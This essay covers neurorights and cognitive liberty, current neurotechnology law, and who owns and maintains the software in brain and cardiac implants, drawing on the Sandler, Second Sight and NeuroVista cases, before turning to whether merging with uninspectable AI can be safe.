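A person who relies on software for part of her thinking may want legal protection against whoever controls the software. Human rights treaties already protect privacy, personal integrity and freedom of thought, but their drafters were not thinking of brain implants. Scholars disagree about whether these rights are enough.

### Four proposed rights

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, argued for four rights against the misuse of neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or change the activity of the nervous system. In practice one act will often violate several of them, but each has cases of its own:

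| Right | What it protects | A case that violates only this right |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | A person's freedom to decide whether to use technology on her own mind | A government forbids an adult to have a safe implant that she wants |
| Mental privacy | Her brain activity, and information about it, against access without permission | A company sells an insurer the brain recordings she made while playing a game |
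| Mental integrity | Her brain against unauthorised interference that harms her | A hacker changes the settings of her brain stimulator, and her tremor returns for an hour |
| Psychological continuity | Her habitual thoughts, preferences and choices against changes she did not agree to | An advertiser shifts her taste in brands with images too brief for her to notice |

Mental integrity has the strictest definition. Someone violates it only by directly manipulating the signals in a person's brain, without her informed consent, and harming her physically or psychologically. A violation of psychological continuity requires no harm, so the advertiser's trick counts as one. Ienca and Andorno took that example from neuromarketing, where a company had tested images that lasted less than 30 milliseconds. This is also a weakness in the proposal, because ordinary advertising changes people's preferences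 too, and hardly anyone calls that a human rights violation. The right would need a threshold for how large or how hidden a change must be to count.

(The right to psychological continuity shares its name with a theory of personal identity but doesn't depend on it. A secret change to a woman's character could violate the right even if she was clearly still the same individual.)

Whether an act violates someone's mind can depend on what counts as part of that mind. *Consent in flux* (2026) reports an argument by Cassinadri and Ienca that removing an implant against the user's will violates both her mental integrity and her psychological continuity, because it cuts her off from part of her extended mind. Anyone who agrees with Adams and Aizawa that thinking happens only inside the skull will reject that reason but could still object to the forced surgery.

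### A right to merge and a right to refuse

Cognitive liberty is older than the rest of the list. *On Neurorights* traces it to work from the early 2000s, including that of Wrye Sententia, who thought nearly every other freedom depended on it. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, defends the idea in her book *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). Her essay *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* (2023) defines it as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. This includes a right to use technologies that change the brain, and a right against unwanted interference with mental privacy and freedom of thought.

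Under this definition, a state could not forbid people to merge with AI just because others find it unnatural. But a right to use a technology doesn't oblige any surgeon to operate or any company to sell, and regulators could still require evidence that an implant works. The usual limits on liberty would also apply if joining a misaligned system would make someone a danger to others.

The same right lets people refuse an implant. An army could not order a soldier to accept one, and a court could not make one a condition of release from prison. Ienca and Andorno defend only this protective half of cognitive liberty, so on their reading the ban in the table would not violate any right. It is hard to think of a case that violates only this narrower right, since forcing a device on someone nearly always means reading or changing their brain. They accept there may be exceptions to the other three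 rights, and leave open whether a state could ever impose treatment on persistent violent offenders.

Some proposals would protect people from merging whether or not they want protection. The Neurorights Initiative, a group that campaigns for five new human rights, includes a right to personal identity, under which technology must not disrupt a person's sense of self. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) asks whether this right would prohibit people from blending with digital technologies, in which case it would be a duty rather than a right. Ienca and Andorno avoid this problem because their right to psychological continuity covers only changes made without consent.

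### Does it include a right to know how the software works?

Cognitive liberty might also entitle people to know how the software in their minds works. The argument would go like this:

1. A person has the right to decide whether software may change how she thinks.
2. She can exercise that right only if she understands what she is agreeing to.
3. To understand that, she must be able to find out how the software works.
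4. She therefore has a right to find out, and the company has a duty to let her.

Step 3 is the weakest, because patients give valid consent to general anaesthesia although doctors don't fully understand how it produces unconsciousness. Chile's law on medical research, which the country's Supreme Court quoted in a case about brain data, requires volunteers to know the purpose, benefits and risks of the research and the alternatives to it before they consent, but doesn't mention how a treatment works. If trials had shown what an implant does and how often it goes wrong, a patient could meet that standard without seeing any code.

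But an implant that runs AI software differs from an anaesthetic in two ways that help step 3. A company can replace the implant's software after the trial, and it might profit from changing what the user wants, whereas an anaesthetic stays the same after its trial and its maker gains nothing from what the patient thinks when she wakes up. Radsch (2026) points out in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that AI agents and chatbots do not owe their users the kind of duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. The user therefore needs to know what the company trained the software to do, who pays for its suggestions, and when it changes. The Chilean law requires researchers to ask for consent again whenever the terms of a study change, unless an ethics committee considers the change minor. Companies could do the same for software updates.

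The argument therefore supports a right to be told what the company knows about the software's aims, risks and changes, but not a right to a full explanation of how a large AI model works, because the company doesn't have one. A stricter rule, under which nobody could consent to software that nobody can explain, would conflict with cognitive liberty itself. For example, it would prevent a woman who can't speak from choosing an implant that uses a language model, even if she understood perfectly well that engineers can't explain the model.

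If people who want an implant for convenience dislike secret software, a company could fairly answer that they are free to refuse it. That is a poor answer to someone who has no other way to speak.

### What the law covers in late 2026

Laws on neurotechnology mostly protect data. Fewer of them deal with interference, and none of the rules below gives a user the right to examine the code in her own device:

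| Rule | Status | Data | Interference | Access to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | In force, but a bill with detailed rules was pending in April 2026 | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Chile's Emotiv ruling (2023) | Decided one user's case | Yes | Partly | No |
| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Not binding | Yes | Yes | Not in UNESCO's summary |
| US state laws | Four states | Yes | No | No |
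| US MIND Act | Bill, in committee in June 2026 | Would order a study | No new rule | No new rule |
| EU rules | In force | Yes | Yes | No, only to personal data and some explanations |

Chile's amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

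The main test so far involved Guido Girardi, a former senator who helped initiate the amendment. He bought an Insight, a headset that records electrical activity in the brain, from the American company Emotiv. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, but his free licence did not let him export them. When he went to court, Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it fully anonymised the data it kept for research.

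In August 2023 the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) ruled for Girardi. It held that accepting a product's terms does not count as agreeing to take part in research, which requires specific consent to a stated purpose. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and the health and customs authorities to review the headset. The court found a breach of mental integrity as well as privacy, even though the headset only records. Its reason was that Emotiv had sold the headset without all the necessary authorisations and before the health authority had evaluated it. Girardi had also asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy and to stop sales until it did, but the court ordered neither.

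The review achieved little. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the health authority decided the headset was not a medical device and therefore fell outside its usual powers, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. It is still unclear who supervises such products in Chile, or how the law treats a score that software infers from a recording.

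UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance on which governments can base national policies. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, it covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. It opposes both open and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. It also calls for governments to address nudging, marketing during sleep, and "closed-loop environments", which are systems that respond to a person's signals and influence that person in turn. These provisions are closer to the concerns about merging than most of the binding rules are.

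Four US states, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut, have laws that treat neural data as highly sensitive, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*. These laws require clear consent and limit resale. Their scope varies, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. California's law covers signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but Connecticut's does not, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm could fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. Colorado protects neural data only when someone uses it for identification.

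The committee also says that the federal MIND Act would establish a national standard, but Congress would need another law to do that even if the bill passed. The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025) directs the Federal Trade Commission to study how to govern neural data. According to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, the commission would have a year to report, and the bill was still in committee in June 2026.

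The European Union has no separate law on neurotechnology. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects everyone's physical and mental integrity and lets people see and correct data about themselves. Its data protection regulation, the GDPR, prohibits the processing of health data except for listed purposes, and Bublitz thinks this already covers much data about the brain. The GDPR also entitles people to some explanation of important decisions that a machine makes about them without human involvement, but a decoder's choice of a word would hardly count as one. The AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, so it would not cover many of the harmless but unwanted changes that the right to psychological continuity is supposed to prevent.

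Data rules do little for a person whose software does part of her thinking. Suppose a speech implant regularly turned "whisky" into "water" but never stored or shared a recording. It would probably comply with all the state laws on neural data. Medical device rules are more likely to address the problem, since they cover whether an implant works.

### Are new rights necessary?

Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg, thinks campaigners should stop lobbying for new neurorights. He cares about the problem; Ienca and Andorno took their definition of cognitive liberty from his earlier work. But he objects to the Neurorights Initiative's list, which includes rights to free will and to equal access to mental augmentation.

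His main worry is that adding new human rights would devalue the existing ones. Human rights limit what elected governments may do, and they carry weight partly because there are few of them. If every important interest becomes a human right, governments will find it easier to treat the whole list as rhetoric. He also thinks campaigners have not shown that existing rights fail. Drafters write human rights in general terms so that they apply to things nobody foresaw. A right to privacy already covers the mind as it covers the bedroom, and it is not obvious why a brain recording deserves separate protection when a log of someone's Google searches may reveal just as much. If the GDPR misses some neural data, lawmakers can add a word to its list of sensitive categories.

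Other scholars share some of these doubts. *Neurorights in the Constitution* quotes the criticism that Chile's reforms are "vague and premature". *Neurorights* (2026) notes a suggestion in the literature that neurorights are better understood as reinterpretations of existing human rights.

Ienca and Andorno anticipated the complaint about too many rights, and reply that human rights have always grown in response to new threats. Genetic testing, for example, led to a new right not to know one's own genetic information. They also argue that traditional privacy rules protect information after a person has expressed or recorded it, whereas a device could take information from her brain before she decides to share it, or even without her knowledge. They apply the legal scholar Philip Alston's criteria for new rights, which include precision and a good chance of international agreement, and conclude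 that all four of their proposed rights pass. Bublitz applies the same criteria to the Initiative's five rights and concludes that they all fail.

Both could be right, since the lists differ. Bublitz is persuasive on free will, because judges should not have to define a term that philosophers have failed to define for centuries. He is probably right about mental privacy as well. Stanford Law School reports that some commentators think ordinary privacy and data protection law could have supported much of the result in the Emotiv case. It replies that the amendment gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status, which could matter if a later government weakened the ordinary law. The case for a new right is strongest for psychological continuity, because influence can change a person without exposing her data or harming her. But the right proposed there is vague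 and covers only neurotechnology, although experiments with writing assistants suggest that text on a screen can shift people's opinions without their noticing.

Neither the old rights nor the new ones define what a company must disclose about its software, so the dispute matters less to someone considering a merger than it seems. A specific law on disclosure would be more useful to that person than another general right, and Bublitz recommends that kind of detailed lawmaking.

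### Consent when competitors have implants

People can also lose much of their freedom to refuse without anyone breaking the law. Suppose ten equally good lawyers compete for one promotion, worth 100 points to each of them. An implant would improve their work, but the operation costs 5 points in risk and discomfort. A lawyer who is the only one with an implant has a 30% chance of promotion, and one who is the only one without has a 2% chance. The expected results for any one lawyer are:

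| | No other lawyer has an implant | All the others have one |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 10 | 2 |
| She accepts | 30 − 5 = 25 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Suppose ten colleagues are competing for one promotion, and each is offered brain surgery that would improve their chances. Each does better by accepting, whether or not the others do. If all ten accept, each still has a one in ten chance of promotion, but they have all had brain surgery and are worse off than if none had. Each signed a consent form, understood the risks, and made a sensible choice given what the others were doing. The forms show that nobody forced them to have the surgery, but not that they wanted to face the choice.

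The example leaves out any benefit to clients. If the implants helped the lawyers make fewer mistakes, the operations might be worthwhile overall, and the pressure would resemble the pressure to learn to use a computer. But a lawyer can't leave an implant at the office as she can a computer, and once she depends on it, she is in a weak position to object if its maker changes the software.

To guard against workplace pressure, UNESCO recommends that employers introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker should be able to opt in and to withdraw at any time, and employers should use neural data only for purposes the workers have agreed to. These rules would work well for a headset that measures a driver's tiredness. They would do less for the lawyers, whose firm could promote whoever does the best work without ever mentioning implants. Rules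 for employers would also not cover self-employed people.

A ban on implants for professional advantage, like the ban on doping in sport, would end the race to get them. It would also stop a lawyer who wanted an implant for its own sake, so it would protect the freedom to refuse by restricting the freedom to merge. Governments could instead forbid employers to require or ask about implants, and keep public services open to people without them. This would protect both freedoms better, but people who refused implants would still lose promotions to people who had them.

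Musk warns that people will be "left behind" unless they merge, which would put the same pressure on everyone at once. If he is right, people who refuse might be unable to earn a living even if the law fully protected their right to refuse.

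## Who owns and maintains software inside a person

A person can own an implant in her body and still have no say over the program that runs it. "Owning" an implant can mean owning the physical device, holding the copyright in its software, controlling the data it records, having the power to update it, or having the power to switch it off. An implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heart and gives it a shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous, shows how these can lie in different hands:

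| What someone can control | Who usually controls it in an implanted defibrillator |
|---|---|
| The physical device | The patient, who carries it in her chest |
| The copyright | The manufacturer, which can keep the code secret |
| The data | Clinic staff, who read it out by radio |
| Updates | The manufacturer, which writes the software, and clinic staff, who change the settings |
| Switching it off | Clinic staff with the right equipment |

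The patient has the hardware, but it is useless to her without software that other people control. This arrangement often works well, since few patients could program a defibrillator. Neuralink's engineers restored Noland Arbaugh's control of his cursor by rewriting his implant's software. Patients have a problem when the people in charge of the software stop maintaining it or won't explain it.

### Karen Sandler's defibrillator

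Karen Sandler is an American lawyer whose heart condition puts her at risk of sudden death. The Outline's *Why can’t Karen Sandler get the source code for her pacemaker?* reports that she asked Medtronic, St. Jude Medical and Boston Scientific, the three main manufacturers of defibrillators, to let her read the code before she chose one. She offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but all three refused, mostly by referring her to people who never called back. Waiting was dangerous, so she had a device implanted in 2008, two years after doctors told her she needed it. Almost ten years later she was due for a replacement and still had not seen any code.

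Sandler also worried about the radio link in newer defibrillators, because its signals were not encrypted. The link lets a monitor at home check the device and an ambulance crew connect to it as they arrive, and adding security could drain the battery. Most patients might accept the risk of an attack for those reasons, but people had threatened Sandler over her work, and without the code neither she nor an expert she trusted could judge how easy an attack would be.

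*Killed by Code* (Sandler, Ohrstrom and colleagues, 2010) makes the general case for publishing the code of implants, so that the public can look for mistakes that regulators and courts are unlikely to find. All large programs contain mistakes. An experienced engineer makes about one per hundred lines, so a program of a million lines would begin with about 10,000, and by the paper's estimate about 1,000 would remain after years of corrections. One such mistake in a defibrillator could kill someone. The FDA was unlikely to examine an implant's software unless the device had already failed repeatedly or been recalled. The threat of lawsuits had also weakened, because the Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients could not sue in state courts over defects in devices the FDA had approved, though the ruling left some room for claims that a manufacturer had broken federal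 rules.

They therefore wanted the FDA to make manufacturers publish the code of life-critical implants, or at least to keep a copy itself in case a manufacturer went bankrupt.

Some of the evidence Sandler and colleagues cite supports remedies other than publishing the code. Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old, died in 2005 when his defibrillator short-circuited. Its manufacturer, Guidant, had noticed the flaw in 2002 and corrected it in new devices, but kept selling the old ones without warning patients or doctors. Reading the code would not have revealed the short circuit. Oukrop needed Guidant to report the failures it knew about, and the FDA to pass those reports on. They also cite a study of medical device recalls between 1983 and 1997, in which 383 of 2,792 quality problems involved software. Basic testing would have caught 98% of the software failures, and a manufacturer can test its own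 code without publishing it.

The case for letting Sandler read the code stands even without those examples. She was about to trust her life to a program, and her offer of confidentiality would have protected the manufacturers from competitors. It is hard to see what they would have lost by accepting it, apart from an engineer's time to answer her questions.

### Second Sight's blind patients

Sandler's manufacturers at least stayed in business. The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant for people blinded by a retinal disease. *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants* describes how a camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processing unit on the user's belt, which turned them into instructions for 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light and dark rather than normal images, but one of them could again make out the stripes of a pedestrian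 crossing.

*Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) explains why Second Sight's Argus II business failed. The device went on sale in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013. American public insurance agreed to pay $150,000 for each device, but surgery and rehabilitation added $350,000, and few eye surgeons knew the procedure. Second Sight had hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years of approval. After nearly a decade, it had reached about 350 and earned around $32 million, having received almost $300 million in investments and grants. It began phasing out the Argus II in 2019 and paused all technical support in 2020.

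Users were bound to need that support. *An update on visual prosthesis* gives the device's lifespan as around five years and notes that few repairs or upgrades are now available. In an account quoted by Science Friday, Barbara Campbell had used her implant for four years when she heard a beep while changing trains in a New York subway station, and the patches of light vanished.

In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg compares the case to "bricking", in which a smart device stops working after its maker drops support. The owner of a bricked speaker can buy another one, but an Argus II user would need eye surgery to replace her implant, and no other company made parts for it.

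Other companies have left many more people in this position. Russo, in *Help in a technological no-man’s land*, lists three of them:

- **NeuroControl**, whose implant restored a hand grasp to 250 people with tetraplegia, went out of business in 2001.
- **Autonomic Technologies**, which made an implant for cluster headaches, ran out of money in 2019. More than 700 people lost the use of the software that controls it.
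- **Nuvectra**, whose spinal stimulators relieved chronic pain, went bankrupt after 3,000 people had received them.

Together with Second Sight's patients, that makes about 4,300 people. Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer with the headache implant, has kept his working with great effort. For most of the others with that implant, the device stopped working long ago and the severe pain came back.

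### NeuroVista and Rita Leggett

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, developed an implant that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. Fifteen Australians received it in a first trial. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a unit in the chest sent the recordings to a device the patient carried. Laboratory computers analysed each person's recordings to identify the patterns that came before a seizure. The device then showed a red light when a seizure was likely.

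In 2010, when she was 49, Rita Leggett received a NeuroVista brain implant that warned her of coming seizures. Her seizures had once thrown her down a flight of stairs and broken her jaw. According to the *New Yorker* article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, the warnings came early enough for her to take medication that prevented the seizures. But NeuroVista could not find new investors after spending $70 million, and in 2013 her neurologist told her the implant had to come out. The Star-Telegram reports that the implant's battery lasted only three years. If a wire had broken or the wound had become infected, the company would not have been there to help. Leggett said she "would've done anything to keep it", and six years after the operation she wept when a journalist asked about it.

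Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen recipients. Four said the implant had given them confidence or a sense of control. One ignored its warnings. Another said it made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed. The woman who was happiest with it said, "it was me, it became me".

Hannah Galvin's account in the *New Yorker* helps explain how an accurate device could make someone miserable. She had coped with epilepsy by thinking about it as little as possible, but her implant correctly detected up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, and its light kept reminding her of them. She felt as if someone else were inside her head, and was enormously relieved when surgeons took the implant out.

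Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the researchers had also worked on the trial, which might have made participants less willing to complain. A patient's feeling that a device is part of her doesn't settle whether it is, although supporters of the extended mind thesis might agree with her. Leggett's loss was serious either way. She went back to living with seizures she could not predict, and nobody offered her counselling. NeuroVista's failure hurt her more than it hurt most other participants because the implant had worked so well for her. It was highly effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial.

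### Is public code safer?

Publishing code helps people who want to repair a device, but it could also help those who want to attack it. Supporters of open code reply that secrecy offers little protection. Sandler and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which researchers attacked a defibrillator of a kind that doctors had implanted in hundreds of thousands of people. The researchers had no source code, but they learned enough from the device's radio signals to read the patient's data, switch off the treatment and make the device deliver shocks that could stop a heart from beating properly.

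In August 2017, the FDA warned about pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, one of the companies that had turned Sandler down. MIT's *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics*, an essay in favour of open standards, says the agency confirmed serious vulnerabilities in 465,000 of them. An attacker could have drained the battery or changed the pacing. The essay blames secrecy, because universal unlocking codes had stayed hidden in the software for years.

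Secrecy did not make the pacemakers safe, but that doesn't prove that someone would have found the flaw sooner if the code had been public. Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source security program OpenSSL, was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014, even though much of the web relied on OpenSSL. Far fewer people would read the code of an implant with 350 users.

Fixing a flaw can also harm patients. If updating a pacemaker went badly wrong in one case in 10,000, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would harm about 46 people. Doctors would have to weigh that harm against the chance of an attack. No pacemaker patient was known to have suffered such an attack when The Outline discussed the problem. Public code would let more people check the update, but it would not remove the risk of installing it.

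Figures from ordinary software slightly favour openness. In a 2010 comparison that Sandler and colleagues cite, open-source teams fixed security flaws in an average of 36 days, compared with 82 days for commercial suppliers. The open-source programs had almost as many flaws, which suggests that openness helps more with fixing flaws than with preventing them. However, the programs were not a random sample, and none of the figures are about implants.

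People with diabetes built OpenAPS, a free program that reads a glucose sensor and automatically adjusts the dose from an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill, so the program is as safety-critical as a pacemaker's. The MIT essay reports that a randomised trial by Burnside and colleagues, published in 2022, found the OpenAPS algorithm safe and effective. This is good evidence that software for the body need not come from a company. But the trial tested the treatment, not the effect of publishing its code. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar programs with public and secret code over many years.

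### The manufacturers' case for secrecy

Manufacturers have a reasonable commercial argument against publishing their code, but it does not justify refusing to show it to a patient who offers to keep it secret. Second Sight's investors lost most of what they put in, and they would have been even less willing to invest if a rival could have studied the results for free. Copyright would stop the rival from copying the code, but not from learning how it worked and writing its own version.

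Liability is another worry. If a patient changes the program and dies, her family may blame the manufacturer, which would then have to prove that the original software was safe. Even a well-meant change could be fatal. A patient tired of unnecessary shocks might raise the heart rate that triggers her defibrillator, which might then do nothing when she needed it.

A manufacturer can let people read an implant's code without letting them change what runs on the device. It can give each approved version a digital signature, made with a secret key, and build the implant to reject any program without one. Patients could then inspect the software, and experts could report mistakes, but only the manufacturer could install a correction. This protects patients from careless changes. However, if the company closes, nobody can sign a new version, so the software can no longer be repaired.

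### What each remedy would have changed

Several remedies could give patients more control, but they solve different problems. In the table, "free software" means open-source software, and "escrow" means depositing code or model weights with a third party, who releases them if the maker stops supporting the product.

| Remedy | Sandler | Second Sight's users | NeuroVista's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
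| Free software | She could have read the code before surgery | Others could have fixed the software, but not made spare parts | Others could have maintained the warning program, but not the implant |
| Copyright exemptions | Researchers could have tested the device legally, without the company's help | Repairs would have been lawful, but still difficult | Almost nothing |
| FDA cybersecurity rules | A better-protected radio link, but no code | Almost nothing once support had ended | Almost nothing |
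| Escrow | Nothing, since the manufacturers stayed in business | Access to the code after 2020 | Access to the code, but no new batteries |
| Essential functions on the device | Nothing, since a defibrillator already works by itself | Very little, since the processor was on the user's belt | Very little, since the hardware needed care |
| A funded duty of support | Nothing | Repairs and spare parts for some years | Possibly new batteries and medical care |

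US copyright law forbids people to break digital locks on software, even in a device they own. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions, which last three years unless it renews them. In 2015, partly because of Sandler's efforts, it approved one for independent security research, and in 2021 it added one for repairing medical devices. An exemption stops a company from using this law against the person who breaks the lock, but it doesn't oblige the company to provide the code, a manual or any help.

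The FDA's rules are stricter than they were when Sandler asked for her code. Since 2023, companies seeking approval for a new device that can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the device's software components. A hospital can use the list to check whether an implant contains a program with a known flaw. Patients still have no right to read the code, and a bankrupt company can't carry out its security plan.

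The MIT essay proposes a "Neuro-Escrow Standard", under which companies seeking approval for high-risk neural devices would have to deposit the source code, the model weights and the keys needed to build the software. This material would enter the public domain if the company went bankrupt or ended support. The essay also proposes requiring basic functions such as walking, grasping and speaking to run on the device, so that they would keep working if a server were lost.

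Escrow would work only if the deposit was complete and up to date, and a company that is running out of money may neglect it. Someone would have to test regularly that the deposited files produce the same program patients have. Publishing the code immediately would give it to attackers just when nobody was responsible for security updates. The escrow agent could instead give the code and the signing key to a hospital group or another manufacturer that agreed to take over, and publish them only if nobody agreed.

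The essay's main example is Second Sight, but users of its Argus II implant needed spare parts more than code. Shared technical standards might have helped them more, because another company could then have made new glasses and processors for the implants already in their eyes. Russo discusses such standards as a remedy, as do Saver and Saver (2026) in *Neural Implants*.

Money would have helped most of all. Saver and Saver, a law professor and a neurologist, recommend that researchers plan for the end of a study in advance and put funds in escrow. Suppose that supporting one Argus II cost $5,000 a year. Ten years of support for 350 people would come to

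350 × $5,000 × 10 = $17.5 million

That is more than half of what Second Sight earned from the device, so it could not have found the money at the end. It could have set aside $50,000 per patient at the start, a third of the price insurers agreed to pay, but that would have made a loss-making product even less attractive. Saver and Saver warn that special rules for neural implants could discourage companies from developing them. Some of the people who lost an implant might then never have had one. That is a real drawback, but patients can at least be told before surgery how long the money for support will last and decide whether a few good years are worth it.

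*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) argues that if an implant becomes part of a person's body, nobody else should own the device or the AI that runs it. It bases this on the principle, established by the abolition of slavery, that nobody may own another person's body or its parts, and says companies should design their business models accordingly. This could prevent a company from repossessing an implant or charging a subscription to keep it switched on. It would not have helped Leggett or Second Sight's users much, because they lost their implants when no one maintained them, and a ban on company ownership does not require anyone to provide maintenance.

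### AI on a company's servers

A person who relies on a large AI model usually has even less control than someone with an implant, since the software is outside her body and she may not own any part of it. A company can end access to a model on its servers within seconds, whereas Leggett's implant stayed in place until a surgeon removed it.

Several companies may each be able to cut off the software. Brad Smith's chat application uses a Neuralink implant and an xAI model. In an arrangement like his, the implant maker could drop the model, the model's developer could withdraw it, or the firm that rents out the computers could cut off an unpaid account. The user may have a contract with only one of these companies.

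The company can also change the model without ending the service. A new version might give shorter answers, avoid certain topics or recommend a sponsor's products. In a speech implant, it might turn the same brain signals into different words. Users may not realise that the software is at fault. *Consent in flux* describes interviews with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the device made a mistake. One was cross with himself because he thought he had not concentrated properly. If an update made such a device worse, its users might try harder instead of complaining.

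A user's dependence also lets the company raise its price. Suppose a woman has organised her work around an AI assistant, and moving to a competitor would take her 60 hours, which she values at $40 each. Switching would cost her $2,400. Over two years, the company could charge up to

$2,400 ÷ 24 = $100

a month more than an equally good competitor before it paid her to leave. If the assistant worked only with a particular implant, the cost of switching would include brain surgery, and the company could charge far more. Bublitz and colleagues fear "app stores" for the brain and monthly subscriptions. Price rules for essential functions, like those for water and electricity, would limit this, though regulators would have to decide which parts of someone's thinking are essential.

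Will Stronge, who runs a British research institute, wants to go further and end private ownership of the tools people think with. He quotes Chalmers's view that stealing a phone is more like assault than theft if the phone is part of its owner's mind. He proposes public funding, open standards, cooperative ownership and perhaps a public AI agency. But a government that ran everyone's AI assistant could also alter or withdraw it, and might have stronger reasons than a company to influence what citizens think. Stronge also suggests assistants that run locally under the user's control, which would avoid that danger better than public ownership.

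A user who ran an open-weight model on her own computer would avoid unwanted updates and price rises, although the model's behaviour would be no easier to explain. The best models are too big to run this way. At one byte per weight, Mistral Large 4 would need about 1,050 gigabytes of memory, more than thirty times what a 32-gigabyte laptop has. A speech implant could keep a small model on the device for basic sentences and use a larger one on a server when it is available. That would protect a user's ability to ask for water or call for help, but it would do less for a writer who relies on the larger model to plan her books.

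Escrow has the same problem. If an AI company closed and released its weights, most users would have nowhere to run them. They could form a cooperative and rent computers together, but its members would have to agree on what to charge, when to update the model and whether to cut off people who did not pay.

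## Whether merging can be safe without inspection

Even if a cooperative kept an AI model running for its members, none of them could tell by examining it how it was affecting their thinking. That is the starting point for a general argument against merging:

1. A merger is safe only if someone can find and correct any process that harms the person or changes her values against her will.
2. Finding such a process requires inspection, by her or by someone she has reason to trust.
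3. Nobody can inspect present AI systems well enough.
4. Therefore nobody can now merge with them safely.

"Safe" should mean that the risk is acceptable compared with the person's alternatives, since no operation is free of risk. A woman who can't speak intelligibly might reasonably accept some chance of infection, and some wrong words every day, from an implant that lets her talk to her family. The same implant would be unsafe for a healthy man who wanted to dictate emails. So the argument might hold for him but not for her.

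The third premise is true of large AI models, since interpretability research has explained only small parts of what they do, but false of the simplest devices, such as a decoder that adds up weighted signals. The first two premises are more open to dispute.

### People cannot inspect their own brains

People already rely on their own brains without being able to inspect them, so a defender of merging can say that adding a second thinking system they can't inspect is nothing new.

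Psychologists have found that people know less about their own thinking than they suppose. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had influenced them, nearly all denied it.

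In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when someone later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mothers used it.

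People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% thought the description made the passage more moving, but students who read a version without it were just as moved. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by guessing what would usually cause it, and that these guesses are sometimes right.

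In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that something had been odd, they caught no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

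Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

Critics have weakened the conclusion that people have no access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, found Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and thought participants might have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to want. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested the wrong thing, because the causes of a decision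 are different from the process of making it. A shopper could know exactly how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had influenced her choice. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it would not reassure someone who fears manipulation, because she wants to know what caused her decision.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students. In some trials the interviewer first left the photograph face down and helped the student recall, moment by moment, how she had looked at the faces and decided. Students noticed 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after this interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without it. The study was small, and the interviewer knew which photographs were swapped. The interviews lasted between 17 and 45 minutes. At half an hour per choice, a person who did nothing else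 could check 32 choices in a sixteen-hour day.

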